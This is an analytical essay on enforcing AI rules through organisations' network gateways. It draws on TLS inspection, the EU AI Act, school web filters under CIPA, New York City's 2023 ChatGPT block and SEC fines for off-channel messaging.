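# Enforcing AI regulation at the network gateways of organisations that use AI

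## What a network gateway can see and what AI law asks of deployers

AI regulation mostly imposes duties on providers, the companies that develop models or AI systems and offer them to others. Some AI laws also bind deployers, the hospitals, banks, ministries and other organisations that use AI systems in their own work. An organisation of any size usually sends its internet traffic through a gateway, which may be an on-site device or a cloud service. The gateway can apply rules to outgoing traffic, known as egress controls. Employers and schools have used gateways since the 1990s to block pornography and malicious software. Gateways can also block a chatbot, record who uses it, or remove a customer's name from a message before sending it. A state could therefore enforce AI rules against deployers at a point they already control. How well that would work depends first on how much of the traffic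 a gateway can read.

### One prompt on its way out

A claims handler at an insurance company who wants a summary of a long medical report might open a public chatbot in the browser on her office laptop, paste in the report and press enter.

When she opens the site, the browser asks a name server for the numerical address of the chatbot's server. If the insurer runs that name server, it has a record that this laptop looked up this domain at this time. It can also refuse to answer, which is one of the simplest ways to block the site. The lookup contains nothing about the medical report. It is also a poor measure of how many prompts she sends, because the laptop remembers the address for a while and the handler may send forty prompts after one lookup. Some browsers send encrypted lookups to an outside name server, and then the insurer gets no information at this stage.

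Next the browser opens a connection under TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Its opening message, the ClientHello, has to name the site it wants, because one machine often hosts many sites. Browsers have normally sent that name in plain text. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, a standard from the IETF, the body that maintains the internet's protocols, calls the name "perhaps the most sensitive information left unencrypted" in the current version, TLS 1.3, and lets browsers encrypt it. According to *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling, Vixie and colleagues, 2026), gateway operators used to read the server's certificate, which was unencrypted under TLS 1.2. TLS 1.3 encrypted the certificate, so they used the server name instead. The paper is a working draft, and two of its five authors work for Broadcom, which sells web gateways, so its complaints about encryption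 come from an interested party, but its description of how gateways work is still useful.

The server name is whatever the browser or other program sends, so a gateway usually treats it as provisional. The gateway opens its own connection to the server, fetches the certificate, and uses the name and certificate to categorise the site and decide whether to inspect further. Even then, the name can differ from the service in use, especially when one machine calls another. This is a problem for AI rules because much model use consists of software calling a provider's interface automatically. Operators also check the name against known internet addresses, but many services can share one address, so blocking it blocks them all.

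At this point the insurer knows the laptop, the domain, the time, and roughly how much data went each way. It can tell that the handler used the chatbot and sent it something much longer than a question. The company's paid account and the handler's private account may use the same domain, in which case the insurer cannot distinguish approved use from shadow AI, the use that an organisation has not approved. A writing assistant inside an office suite may also share the suite's domain, which makes its traffic hard to pick out. The insurer sees the medical report only as a few kilobytes of unreadable data.

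To see more, the gateway must decrypt the connection, a technique called TLS inspection. A browser trusts a site because a certificate authority, an organisation on a list in the browser or operating system, has signed the site's certificate. The insurer adds its own authority to that list on every managed device, meaning every laptop or phone it configures. When the handler's browser requests the chatbot, the gateway answers in the chatbot's place with a certificate for that domain, which it has just made and signed. It decrypts what the browser sends, reads it, and encrypts it again over a second connection to the real server. *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) noted that users are unlikely to notice unless they check the chain of certificates by hand. Some sites use key pinning, which tells browsers to accept only certain keys. The paper noted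 that, contrary to common belief, pinning does not prevent inspection, because Chrome, Firefox and Safari skipped the check whenever the chain ended in an authority that an administrator had installed.

Now the gateway can see the page's full address, the account, the prompt containing the whole medical report, and the summary that comes back.

All of this assumes a managed laptop, which the insurer can set to send its traffic through the gateway even when the handler works from home. If she uses her own phone on the office Wi-Fi, a gateway in transparent mode can intercept its traffic without any change to the phone. Campling and colleagues say that many schools filter pupils' own devices this way. But the phone does not trust the insurer's certificate authority, so the gateway gets only the server name. If she switches to mobile data, it gets nothing.

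The gateway then matches the site's address against a list. CNIL's *Recommandation sur le déploiement d’un serveur mandataire web filtrant* (2026), guidance on web filters from the French data protection authority, describes the usual arrangement. The filter's vendor sorts sites into categories and keeps them up to date, the organisation adds its own lists of sites to block or allow, and each group of staff gets a profile, so that the purchasing team, for example, can reach online shops that nobody else can. An AI rule would work the same way, with a category for generative AI. The gateway can recognise by name only the sites on its list, which may not include a chatbot that launched last week. Some filters query the vendor's cloud when an address is missing from the local copy, so a new site goes unrecognised only until the vendor notices it.

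Finally, the gateway decides what to do with the request. It can allow or block it knowing only the domain. It can log it, and CNIL's list of what a log may hold includes the user's identity, the laptop's address, all or part of the web address, the time, the category, and the action, including whether the user overrode a block. It can warn the handler with a page that asks her to confirm or sends her to an approved tool. Her browser must trust the gateway's certificate, or she will see a connection error with no explanation. It can also redact the request, replacing the policyholder's name and letting the rest through. Redaction would probably suit the insurer best because the handler still gets her summary, but it works only on decrypted text. Data loss prevention software, which does the redacting, finds card numbers easily because they have a fixed form, but a diagnosis in ordinary prose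 is much harder to find. Many firms buy these functions as part of a cloud access broker, a service that finds and controls the cloud applications their staff use.

### What inspection costs

To see anything beyond the domain name, the organisation has to decrypt its own staff's connections. There are two objections to this. One concerns security, and the evidence for it is old but points to serious problems.

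Durumeric and colleagues found a way for a web server to detect interception. Browsers identify themselves to the server, and each opens TLS connections in a characteristic way. If a connection is labelled as Firefox but opens differently, a product in the middle has intercepted it. They applied the test to nearly eight billion connections over a week and found interception in 4.0 per cent of those to Firefox's update servers, 6.2 per cent of those to a group of shopping sites, and 10.9 per cent of American connections to Cloudflare, a large content network. These figures include antivirus programs on home computers, so they do not measure how many employers inspect traffic. Of the connections intercepted by network equipment, 62 per cent were less secure than the browser's own would have been, and 58 per cent had severe weaknesses that would let an attacker intercept them later. The researchers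 also tested twelve corporate products with default settings in early 2016. Eleven exposed connections to known attacks, and five introduced severe flaws, such as failing to check properly that a site's certificate was genuine.

Vendors have had ten years to improve, and the study did not cover Zscaler's cloud inspection service because the company supplied no trial, so the study's numbers should not be read as a description of gateways in 2026. Inspection still concentrates risk, because one appliance may serve hundreds or thousands of clients and a single flaw in it weakens all of them, as *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances* (Waked, Mannan and Youssef, 2018) points out. *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019), a notice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, passed on a National Security Agency paper about managing the same risks. A regulator that made inspection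 compulsory would require thousands of organisations to run such equipment, including small organisations that have trouble running it well.

Privacy is the other objection, and in France, at least, evidence rules for AI could conflict with the data protection regulator's advice. CNIL advises employers to exempt banking, health and government sites from decryption, to keep the content of requests only when the filter detects malicious code, and to justify any log that they hold for longer than six months to a year. An AI regulator who wanted proof of what staff had typed into a chatbot would be asking employers to store roughly what CNIL advises them not to keep. The conflict is only partial, because CNIL's recommendation is not binding and does not cover data loss prevention. Under the recommendation, an employer can run a filter on the ground of its own legitimate interest, but it can claim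 a legal obligation to filter only where a legal text explicitly provides for that. Europe's general duty to keep personal data secure is not enough. By the same reasoning, a general duty to use AI responsibly would hardly be enough either, so a state that wanted controls at the gateway would have to name them in law.

### Why a state might turn to deployers

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest example of a law that separates providers from deployers. According to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system "under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. An organisation can be both, and becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a system it commissioned. The claims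 handler is plainly working, so the exception for personal activity does not help her employer. But because her chatbot is shadow AI that the insurer never approved, it is open to argument whether the insurer is using it under its authority.

Among other duties, the Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions for use. How far a gateway can help with such duties depends on which fact makes a use unlawful. The domain is enough to detect use of a forbidden service, but the gateway needs the text of requests if the law forbids sending patients' records to an outside company. The Act also bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical and safety purposes. A lawful and an unlawful request to such a system may be identical, because the difference lies in what the employer does with the answer, which never crosses the network.

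Deployers are attractive targets for enforcement mainly because of where they are. *Internet Points of Control* (Zittrain, 2003) examined where states could act against illegal pornography and pirated music online. It divided the path of data into five phases: the source, the source's internet service provider, the "cloud" in the middle, the destination's service provider, and the destination itself. A state can try to intervene at each phase, but each has its own weakness. Sources may be abroad and can ignore a judgment; in 2001 an American court was unwilling to enforce a French ruling against Yahoo. Individuals at the destination are local but far too numerous to prosecute one by one. Zittrain compared them with shoppers who owe tax on goods from out of state and rarely pay it, while shops collect sales tax fairly reliably.

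Zittrain observed that filtering at the destination works when a computer's owner and its user are different people and the owner wants the filter or is required to have it. At home the law can usually compel only the user, but at work it can compel the employer. In his account, the law had already led employers to filter without ordering them to. A survey in 2000 found that 40 per cent of large and medium-sized American businesses blocked some websites. One motive was the fear that pornography on office screens would expose them to claims of a hostile working environment.

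Zittrain favoured enforcement through the destination's service provider, which has "equipment and assets within the reach of the interested jurisdiction". Pennsylvania had just tried this with a 2002 law that gave service providers five business days to block child pornography after notice from the state's attorney general. The first known target, WorldCom, refused informal requests and complied with a court order, but said it could not tell Pennsylvanians from its other customers, so it applied the blocks to everyone. Zittrain thought that better engineering would solve such problems. A federal court struck the law down in 2004, largely because the blocks had cut off large numbers of lawful sites. A mistaken block at one employer's gateway would affect only that employer's staff.

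Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, apply the argument from location to AI. Few countries host the companies that build the most advanced models, but every country hosts companies that use them, and a state can penalise those companies without foreign help. Hacker and colleagues add that deployers are numerous and mostly of ordinary size, so they cannot outspend the regulator on staff as the largest technology firms can, and that a firm that obeys the rules has a reason to report a competitor that does not. They mainly have in mind businesses that build applications on other companies' models. The point about reporting applies less well to an insurer whose staff use a chatbot, because competitors are unlikely to find out if it breaks the rules.

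The two accounts are also in tension. Zittrain favoured service providers because there were few of them. The ten largest in the United States had about two-thirds of the market by revenue in 2000, so an order to a handful covered most of the public. Hacker and colleagues favour deployers because there are many, which makes each one easier to beat but leaves more of them to inspect. I doubt that any regulator could check gateway settings at every insurer and clinic in a country, so in practice this kind of enforcement would rely on audits, reports of breaches, and organisations' fear of being caught. Hacker and colleagues also concede that deployers cannot deal with some risks of general-purpose AI at all.

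Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish people who did not commit an offence but could have prevented it. The standard example is accountants whose clients commit fraud, and another is employers who hire immigrants without the right to work. He set four conditions. First, penalties on the wrongdoers must be unable to deter serious misconduct. This is true of a foreign provider that ignores the regulator, but mostly not of one with offices and bank accounts in the country. Second, the third party's own incentives to prevent the misconduct must be missing or too weak. The insurer already has good reason to keep medical reports out of a public chatbot, but much less reason to stop a tool that saves it money and treats somebody else unfairly, such as a careless program for screening job applicants. Third, the third party must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct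 reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them. The obvious problem here is that the handler can use a phone instead. Fourth, the law must be able to get the third party to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost, taking into account the security and privacy risks of decryption.

Kraakman's scheme assumes that the gatekeeper and the wrongdoer are different people. That is true when the handler breaks company policy, but not when the insurer's own management bought an unlawful system. In that case the gateway belongs to the wrongdoer, and the network team will add the system to the list of permitted sites.

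### How much a gateway stops

The reliability that Kraakman asks for can be expressed as the share of regulated use that a gateway stops. That share equals coverage (the share of regulated use that crosses the gateway), multiplied by the share of that use the gateway recognises and the share of recognised use on which it acts, minus displacement (the part that moves to a channel the organisation cannot see).

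Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 per cent of regulated use passes through the gateway, that the gateway recognises 70 per cent of that use, and that it acts on 90 per cent of what it recognises. The gateway then acts on about 50 per cent of regulated use (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.50). If a fifth of the stopped use moves to phones, the share falls to about 40 per cent. About 60 per cent of regulated use is then untouched, even though each of the three initial rates is at least 70 per cent. The table varies these figures.

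| Invented case | Crosses gateway | Recognised | Acted on | Moves to phones | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Much better recognition | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Half of use never crosses | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Stricter block, more evasion | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.28 |

The last row shows why the factors cannot be set one at a time. A block with no exceptions gives people more reason to switch to their phones than a warning or a barely noticeable redaction does, so an organisation can raise the share it acts on and end up stopping less. The averages also make the gateway look more effective than it is, because coverage is probably lowest for the uses that a regulator cares about most. Someone who knows that a use is forbidden will tend to keep it off the office network. If a rule requires only a record, logging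 counts as action, and there is much less evasion to subtract.

The product leaves out overblocking, the blocking of uses that the rule was not meant to cover, which can be large even when the error rate sounds small. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 prompts cross a gateway in a day and 500 of them contain material that the rule covers. The gateway catches 70 per cent of those, which is 350. If it also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 9,500, it makes 190 mistaken flags, over a third of its total of 540. Mistaken blocks this frequent give staff another reason to bypass the gateway by using their phones.

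An organisation can read only one factor in the product directly from its gateway's logs, the share of recognised use on which the gateway acted. A company that reports blocking 98 per cent of attempts is reporting only that share. To estimate how much use the gateway failed to recognise, somebody has to review a sample of the traffic it let through. To learn about use that never crossed the gateway, the organisation needs another source, such as asking staff in confidence which AI tools they use and on which devices.

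## Web filters in American schools and libraries since 2000

American schools and public libraries have enforced rules on web use at the gateway for a quarter of a century. The Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), which became law in December 2000, gives them federal money for internet access on condition that they filter it. The law targets pornography, but a state that wanted deployers to police AI use would probably copy its design, in which the state writes the rule and each organisation applies it to its own traffic. Researchers have measured what such filters let through and what they wrongly blocked, which an organisation cannot learn from its own logs.

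### A filter in return for a discount

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, wrote the rules for the E-rate, a programme that gives schools and libraries discounts on communications services. According to the FCC's *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA)*, a guide for the public, a school or library that takes a discount on internet access must hold a public meeting, adopt an internet safety policy and run a filter. The filter must block pictures that are obscene, child pornography or, on computers that minors use, "harmful to minors". EduTech, a North Dakota education service, explains that a minor here means anyone under 17. Schools must also monitor what minors do online. Libraries can also get federal technology grants on terms similar to those for E-rate discounts.

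The filter requirement covers only pictures, so text falls outside it however explicit it is. CIPA also allows staff to switch the filter off while an adult uses the computer for "bona fide research or other lawful purposes". Some libraries asked the FCC to exempt staff-only computers. The FCC refused because the statute made no such exception and staff could have the filter switched off when needed.

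Each year the organisation certifies that it complies by ticking a box on a form it already files to get the discount. The FCC estimated that reading and ticking the box would take no more than a minute (Federal Register, 2001). Some schools and libraries objected that gathering the information would take longer, and the FCC replied that CIPA, not its own rules, required that work. A school without a filter could tick a different box in its first year, promising to install one by the next. About 83,700 schools and 9,000 libraries had received discounts in the year to June 2000, so inspecting each one would have been a very large job.

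### The challenge in the Supreme Court

The American Library Association, individual libraries, library users and website publishers sued over the public-library provisions, but not those for schools (Education Week, 2003). In 2002 a federal district court sided with them, holding that any library that filtered as CIPA required would violate the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), although no single opinion had the support of five justices.

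Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote for four of the six. Congress may attach conditions to its money, he wrote, but may not use them to induce anyone to act unconstitutionally. He therefore had to decide whether a library that chose to filter would violate the Constitution, and he thought it would not. Libraries have always chosen their books, most leave out pornography, and courts do not demand a special justification for that. Nobody could review the whole web item by item, so it was reasonable for a library to exclude certain categories and allow the rest.

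Rehnquist accepted that filters block innocent pages, but he reasoned that a reader could ask a librarian to unblock the page or switch off the filter. The government's lawyer had told the Court that an adult would not have to give a reason for asking. Some readers might be too embarrassed to ask, but in Rehnquist's view the Constitution did not protect them from embarrassment. Libraries could still offer unfiltered access without the federal money, and he did not regard the government's refusal to pay for it as a punishment.

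Justices Kennedy and Breyer supplied the fifth and sixth votes, and both relied heavily on the right to have the filter lifted. Kennedy wrote that "there is little to this case" if a librarian would lift the filter for an adult without significant delay. If some libraries could not do this, adults could sue. Breyer compared asking a librarian to lift the filter to requesting a book from closed stacks. He applied a stricter test than Rehnquist, weighing the harm to speech against the law's purpose.

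The dissenters doubted that the right to ask for blocked material would work. Justice Stevens pointed out that readers who do not know what the filter hides have no reason to ask for it. He compared this to a library keeping many of its books in unmarked locked rooms. He had no objection to libraries choosing to filter, as 7 per cent of public libraries had done on all their terminals by 2000, but he opposed Congress imposing that choice on the rest. He also thought that withholding a benefit could suppress speech as effectively as a penalty. A single discounted connection obliged a library to filter all its computers, including those it had paid for itself.

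Justice Souter, joined by Justice Ginsburg, read the statute more literally, as providing that a library "may" lift the filter but does not have to. The FCC had declined to tell libraries when they should lift it, and the district court had noted that unblocking might take days in a small branch. Souter would have upheld the law if only children's interests had been at stake, because he accepted that the state had a compelling reason to shield them. He thought this reason could not justify restricting adults, since a library could keep children on filtered terminals and leave others open to adults. He also noted that vendors kept their category lists secret, so libraries did not know exactly what they were blocking.

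Libraries had to work out for themselves how to run the exception. Minow, a writer on library law, argued in *Lawfully Surfing the Net* that the safest course was to overblock as little as possible and make the filter easy to switch off. The same advice would suit an American agency that wanted public bodies to filter AI services. The judgment makes a funding condition look safer in court than a fine for failing to filter. Two of the six votes for the judgment depended on a quick way to undo mistakes. The judgment is a weaker guide for private employers, since Rehnquist's argument relied on libraries' traditional freedom to choose what they stock.

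### What a stricter setting gained and cost

While the case was before the courts, the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research charity, paid for a test of the filters that schools and libraries used. In *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, Richardson, Resnick and colleagues imitated a teenager searching the web. They ran 24 searches for health information and six for pornography, then sorted the 3,987 results by hand, classing 2,467 as health information, 516 as pornography and the rest as neither. They ran these addresses, along with a list of 586 leading health sites for teenagers, through seven filters, six of them common in schools and libraries, and tested each filter at two or three levels of strictness.

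The table gives the average rates. The last column, calculated from them, shows how many extra health sites each step up in strictness blocked for every extra pornographic site, assuming a pupil encountered equal numbers of each.

| Setting | Pornography blocked | Health sites blocked | Extra health sites lost per extra pornographic site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% | |
| Moderate | 90% | 5% | about 1 |
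| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% | about 19 |

The published rates are rounded, so the 19 is approximate. Moving from the loosest setting to the strictest blocked 4 more pornographic sites in every 100, but also 22 to 23 more health sites in every 100. The strictest setting still let 9 per cent of the pornography through. Pupils also come across health pages more often than pornographic ones. The study's own searches returned almost five health pages for each pornographic one, and on that mix, moving to the strictest setting would block about 27 extra health pages for each extra pornographic page.

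KFF's own summary, *See No Evil* (2002), concluded that filters could block pornography without much harm to health research so long as schools avoided the strictest settings. The averages somewhat understate the problem with the least restrictive setting, which blocked about 10 per cent of the health sites in searches for terms such as "safe sex", "condoms" and "gay". A teenager with nobody to ask is quite likely to type those words. The choice of setting mattered more than the choice of product. Schools and libraries chose the setting themselves, and they seem to have leaned towards caution. InternetNews' *Study* reported that only one of 20 school districts and library systems surveyed used the least restrictive level. The sample is small, but schools also have an incentive to be cautious. A school that lets pornography through may face angry parents, while a pupil who cannot open a page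 about contraception will probably just give up.

The test covered the filters of 2002, which judged pages by their text. The district court found that none of the companies it heard from used image recognition to sort pages, although CIPA covers only images. Software now recognises images much better. Encryption, however, has made filtering less precise, because a school that does not decrypt its traffic can block a whole site but not a single page on it.

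Better software would not remove the mismatch between a vendor's categories and the law's. Whether a picture is obscene depends partly on local community standards, which no vendor's "pornography" category applies. The American Library Association's *Why Filters Won't Protect Children or Adults* concludes from this that no filter complies with CIPA. The association lost the lawsuit over CIPA and is not neutral, but it is right on this narrow point. An AI rule that depends on what the AI is used for would have the same problem.

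Campaigners have collected many examples of overblocking. Teachers in Rhode Island found the Smithsonian museums' website blocked in the middle of lessons, according to *Access Denied*, a report by the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The National Coalition Against Censorship (NCAC) describes a review of almost 100 tests and studies with hundreds of such cases. These collections prove that serious mistakes happen, but they cannot show how often, because they leave out the pages that a filter handled correctly. The Kaiser test is much better evidence of the error rate.

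### Whether children saw less

A filter that blocks 87 per cent of pornographic sites in a laboratory may not necessarily reduce what children see by 87 per cent, because children also use other connections. *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material*, Przybylski and Nash's study of home filters, is useful here because it records what young people said they had seen on any device and in any place.

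Their first analysis used a 2010 survey of children aged 11 to 16 and their parents in 25 European countries, with usable answers from 13,176 pairs. Twenty-three per cent of parents said they used filters. Children answered privately, on paper in a sealed envelope, whether they had seen any of four kinds of sexual image in the past year. Among children without filters, 23 per cent had seen at least one kind, against 16 per cent of those with filters. The difference was about 7 percentage points, or roughly 30 per cent. At that rate, 15 households would have to use filters to prevent one more child from seeing any of these images. For violent pornography alone, 77 households would have to use them.

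Przybylski and Nash had set ten households as the most that would count as a practical benefit, a threshold borrowed from medicine, so they judged the effect too small to matter. The cut-off is debatable, since a filter costs less than most medical treatments and has no side effects beyond overblocking. The more serious problem is that the effect disappeared in their 2018 survey of 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15 and their parents, for which the researchers had published their analysis plan in advance. Nearly half the parents used filters. In homes with and without filters, about 39 per cent of the teenagers had seen some sexual material in the previous six months. Teenagers in filtered homes were more likely to have seen violent pornography, 14 per cent compared with 7 per cent.

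Filters are unlikely to have caused that last result. Parents who have found something alarming on a child's phone may well install a filter afterwards, and a survey taken at one moment cannot separate this from the filter's own effect. The same weakness applies to the main finding. If worried parents filter more, their children's exposure would have been higher without the filter, so the comparison understates the filter's effect. All the answers were self-reported, and nobody checked that the filters were working. The study therefore does not justify its conclusion that filters are "entirely ineffective", but it gives good reason to doubt that a filter that does well in a laboratory test protects children nearly as well in practice.

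Przybylski and Nash asked whether compulsory, publicly funded filters in schools were still worth their cost, though neither of their surveys measured them. It is hard to establish how often pupils get round school filters. They can use a proxy site that fetches the blocked page under its own address, a VPN that hides the destination in an encrypted tunnel, or a phone on mobile data. CIPA's paperwork has no figures on this. In 2001 some respondents asked the FCC to require schools to count attempts to reach forbidden pictures, how often the filter succeeded or failed, and how often it blocked pages by mistake. Even these counts would have missed pupils using mobile data. Other respondents objected that counting would be a burden and might violate pupils' privacy. The FCC agreed that the proposal went beyond the statute and rejected it.

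### ChatGPT joins the list

The filters were still in place when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the first week of January 2023, New York City's public schools, the largest school district in the country, blocked it on their devices and networks (Klein, 2023, *New York City Blocks ChatGPT at Schools. Should Other Districts Follow?*). A department spokesperson, quoted by Fox News, cited concerns about the safety and accuracy of the chatbot's content and its effect on learning, since it "does not build critical-thinking and problem-solving skills". Los Angeles and other large districts also blocked it (Education Week, 2023).

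CIPA did not require the district to block ChatGPT, because the law's list covers only certain kinds of images and ChatGPT then produced only text. The district was worried about cheating. It could block the chatbot easily because it already had a filter, which Congress had in effect required for a different purpose, and staff who maintained a list of restricted sites. They only had to add ChatGPT to the list.

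Schools could still ask to have the block on ChatGPT lifted for their staff and pupils. David Banks, the schools chancellor, explained in Chalkbeat, an education news site, that ChatGPT was in the same class as YouTube, Netflix and Roblox, which schools could also ask to have opened. Adults have a similar right to have a library's filter lifted, but here the school had to make the request.

The block was badly matched to its purpose. Pupils mostly use chatbots to cheat on homework, which they could do on a family computer outside the school's network. In the terms of the earlier calculation, the filter could recognise ChatGPT's domain almost perfectly and block it every time, yet still miss most of the use that worried teachers because its coverage was so low. The block did reach use in class, where teachers were already present.

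On 18 May 2023 the district lifted the block, as Bloomberg Law's *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After ‘Knee-Jerk’ Ban* (2023) reported. Banks wrote that the "knee-jerk fear and risk" had overlooked what the technology could do for pupils and teachers, and that pupils would work in a world where understanding it was crucial. He did not mention evasion. The district had decided that the use it was blocking was worth having, which is a different problem from a filter that pupils can get around. It had blocked the whole tool to stop one use of it, and the loss of the other uses mattered more as teachers learned what they were.

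Legislators have also tried to extend the E-rate condition to social media. In January 2025 a group of senators introduced the Kids Off Social Media Act, which would require schools that take the discount to keep pupils off social media on their subsidised networks. A list of blocked domains suits that rule fairly well, because a handful of companies run most of the platforms. A similar condition for chatbots would be harder to write, now that word processors and search engines include them. CIPA's existing rule is also hard to apply to AI, because a chatbot can generate a new picture for each pupil, and a filter that works from a list of addresses has no entry for a new picture. Without inspecting the images, the school can only allow or block the whole service.

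### What the schools certified

Money was an obvious reason for schools to comply, but probably not the only one. Library discounts alone came to $58.5 million in the year to June 2002. A school that knowingly violated its certification had to repay its discounts for the period of the violation, and could have them back once it complied. According to EduTech, some libraries gave up their internet discounts rather than filter, so those that objected strongly enough could refuse. Many others had already been moving towards filters. Internet For Lawyers, citing a survey by the magazine *Library Journal*, put the share of libraries that filtered at 25 per cent in 2000 and 43 per cent in 2002, before the Supreme Court upheld the requirement for libraries. Almost all of those that filtered did so on every children's terminal, and fewer than half filtered the adult ones.

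Under Kraakman's test, a good gatekeeper is a third party that is both willing and able to prevent the misconduct. Schools were willing to filter the web because neither they nor parents wanted children looking at pornography in the library, and because overblocking mainly affected pupils and teachers, who had little say over the settings. Employers might not have similar reasons to enforce an AI rule, and a private insurer may receive no public subsidy that the state could threaten to withdraw. Funding conditions would work best on schools, universities and hospitals that depend on public money.

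Even with willing gatekeepers, the FCC checked very little. In 2001 some respondents wanted schools to certify that their filters were effective. The commission refused, because the statute did not require it and it would burden schools further. It presumed that Congress did not mean to punish organisations that had acted reasonably and in good faith with the software available. It expected to have to check whether a certificate was true "rarely, if ever", since schools would fear losing the discount and upsetting parents. When schools bought services together, the group's leader had to collect the members' certificates but did not have to verify them.

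The certificate recorded only that a school had a filter, so schools on the loosest and strictest settings ticked the same box, although the strictest setting blocked about seventeen times as many health sites. Congress had required another agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, to open a public consultation within 18 months on whether filters worked. The consultation could assess the products in general, but the Kaiser test had found that the settings mattered more, and those differed from school to school.

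The FCC's restraint was partly reasonable, because asking 83,700 schools to log and classify every blocked page would have been expensive and intrusive. But Richardson and colleagues had shown that a filter's errors could be measured with a list of already classified sites and a computer behind the filter. An inspector could run such a list on a pupil's computer in a random sample of schools, at each school's own settings, and report how much pornography the filter missed and how many health sites it blocked, without reading anything a pupil had typed. An AI regulator could do much the same by sending test prompts from an ordinary office laptop.

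## Wall Street fines for messages on personal phones

Under CIPA, a school complies if it has a filter and certifies that it does. American securities law is stricter with brokerage firms, which must be able to produce their business messages when a regulator asks for them. If a banker discusses a deal on WhatsApp from a personal phone and the firm has no copy, the firm has broken the law, even if it monitors every message on its own systems. Since December 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, has imposed $2.3 billion in penalties on banks, brokers and fund managers for breaching this duty. The cases concern people texting each other and hardly involve AI, but they show how organisations behave when the law holds them responsible for conduct that their gateways cannot detect.

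### The duty to keep a copy

The SEC's Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account, to keep all communications they send or receive that relate to their "business as such". They must keep these for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. A separate rule requires investment advisers to keep written communications about matters such as advice and orders for five years. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and swaps, has its own record-keeping rules.

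The broker-dealer rule has contained the phrase "business as such" since 1961 without defining it, as the law firm Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026) points out. In 2001 the SEC said that whether a firm must keep a message depends on the message's content and audience, not on whether it is on paper or electronic.

Firms must have the record, but they can choose how to get it. In practice they archived messages that passed through systems they ran. The SEC's *In the Matter of Qatalyst Partners LP* (2024), an order against a San Francisco broker-dealer, describes a careful example of this practice. Qatalyst stored all messages sent through approved channels, and its compliance staff read a random sample. It did not monitor WhatsApp or WeChat on its employees' own phones. A network gateway would also have missed messages that those phones sent over mobile data.

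### JPMorgan and the firms that followed

The first large case was against JPMorgan's brokerage arm. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures and Agrees to Pay $125 Million* (2021), the firm admitted that from at least January 2018 to November 2020 its employees often discussed securities business by text, WhatsApp and personal email, and that it kept none of these messages. Employees did this openly across the firm, including managing directors and other senior supervisors whose job was to enforce the policy against it. The same day, the bank agreed to pay the CFTC another $75 million for similar conduct going back to 2015.

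In September 2022 the SEC (2022) announced settlements with 16 more firms, including the brokerage arms of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citigroup and Barclays. Eight of them, together with their affiliates, paid $125 million each. Supervisors and senior executives at these firms had also taken part in the messaging. The CFTC fined affiliates of the same financial groups $710 million, bringing the day's total to $1.8 billion, according to Shearman & Sterling's *SEC And CFTC Orders Concerning Electronic Communications*.

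The SEC then moved on to smaller firms, settling with 26 of them at once in August 2024. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Enforcement Sweep Regarding Off-Channel Communications Net 26 More Settlements* (2024) gives the range of penalties. "Off-channel" is the industry's term for business messages sent outside the systems a firm has approved. The SEC's *Eleven Firms to Pay More Than $88 Million Combined* (2024) covers another group that settled six weeks later. The table leaves out several other settlements made between these dates.

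| Announced | Firms charged by the SEC | Total SEC penalties | Penalty per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 1 (JPMorgan) | $125 million | $125 million |
| September 2022 | 16 | over $1.1 billion | $10 million to $125 million |
| August 2024 | 26 | over $390 million | $400,000 to $50 million |
| September 2024 | 12 | $88 million | nothing to $35 million |

At JPMorgan, the people who should have been willing gatekeepers, in Kraakman's sense, were sending the messages themselves. They probably had ordinary reasons, such as a client who preferred WhatsApp, but a firm is unlikely to enforce a rule that its own managing directors break.

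### How regulators found the messages

The JPMorgan case began because a text message leaves a copy on at least two phones. The CFTC was investigating some of the bank's trading and had subpoenaed communications (CFTC, 2021). A third party gave CFTC staff messages showing that JPMorgan's traders were using personal texts and WhatsApp, including some messages the bank should have produced. When the CFTC raised this, the bank replied that it already knew the practice was widespread and longstanding.

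Something similar had happened at a smaller broker, JonesTrading. The SEC found that its representatives had texted one another and customers about the size, timing and pricing of trades. In an unrelated investigation, SEC staff had requested records that included some of these texts, but the firm could not supply the texts because it had never stored them.

The SEC would not have uncovered dozens of firms through this kind of luck. In September 2021 it began a general inquiry into whether broker-dealers were keeping messages from personal devices. For the September 2022 cases, the firms gathered messages from the phones of a sample of their staff, including senior and junior investment bankers and traders in debt and equities. This gave the SEC messages that the firms' own systems had never recorded. The SEC called the off-channel messages "pervasive" without saying what share of business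 messages they made up. It did not need to know the share, because a firm that fails to keep required records is liable whether it is missing a tenth of them or half.

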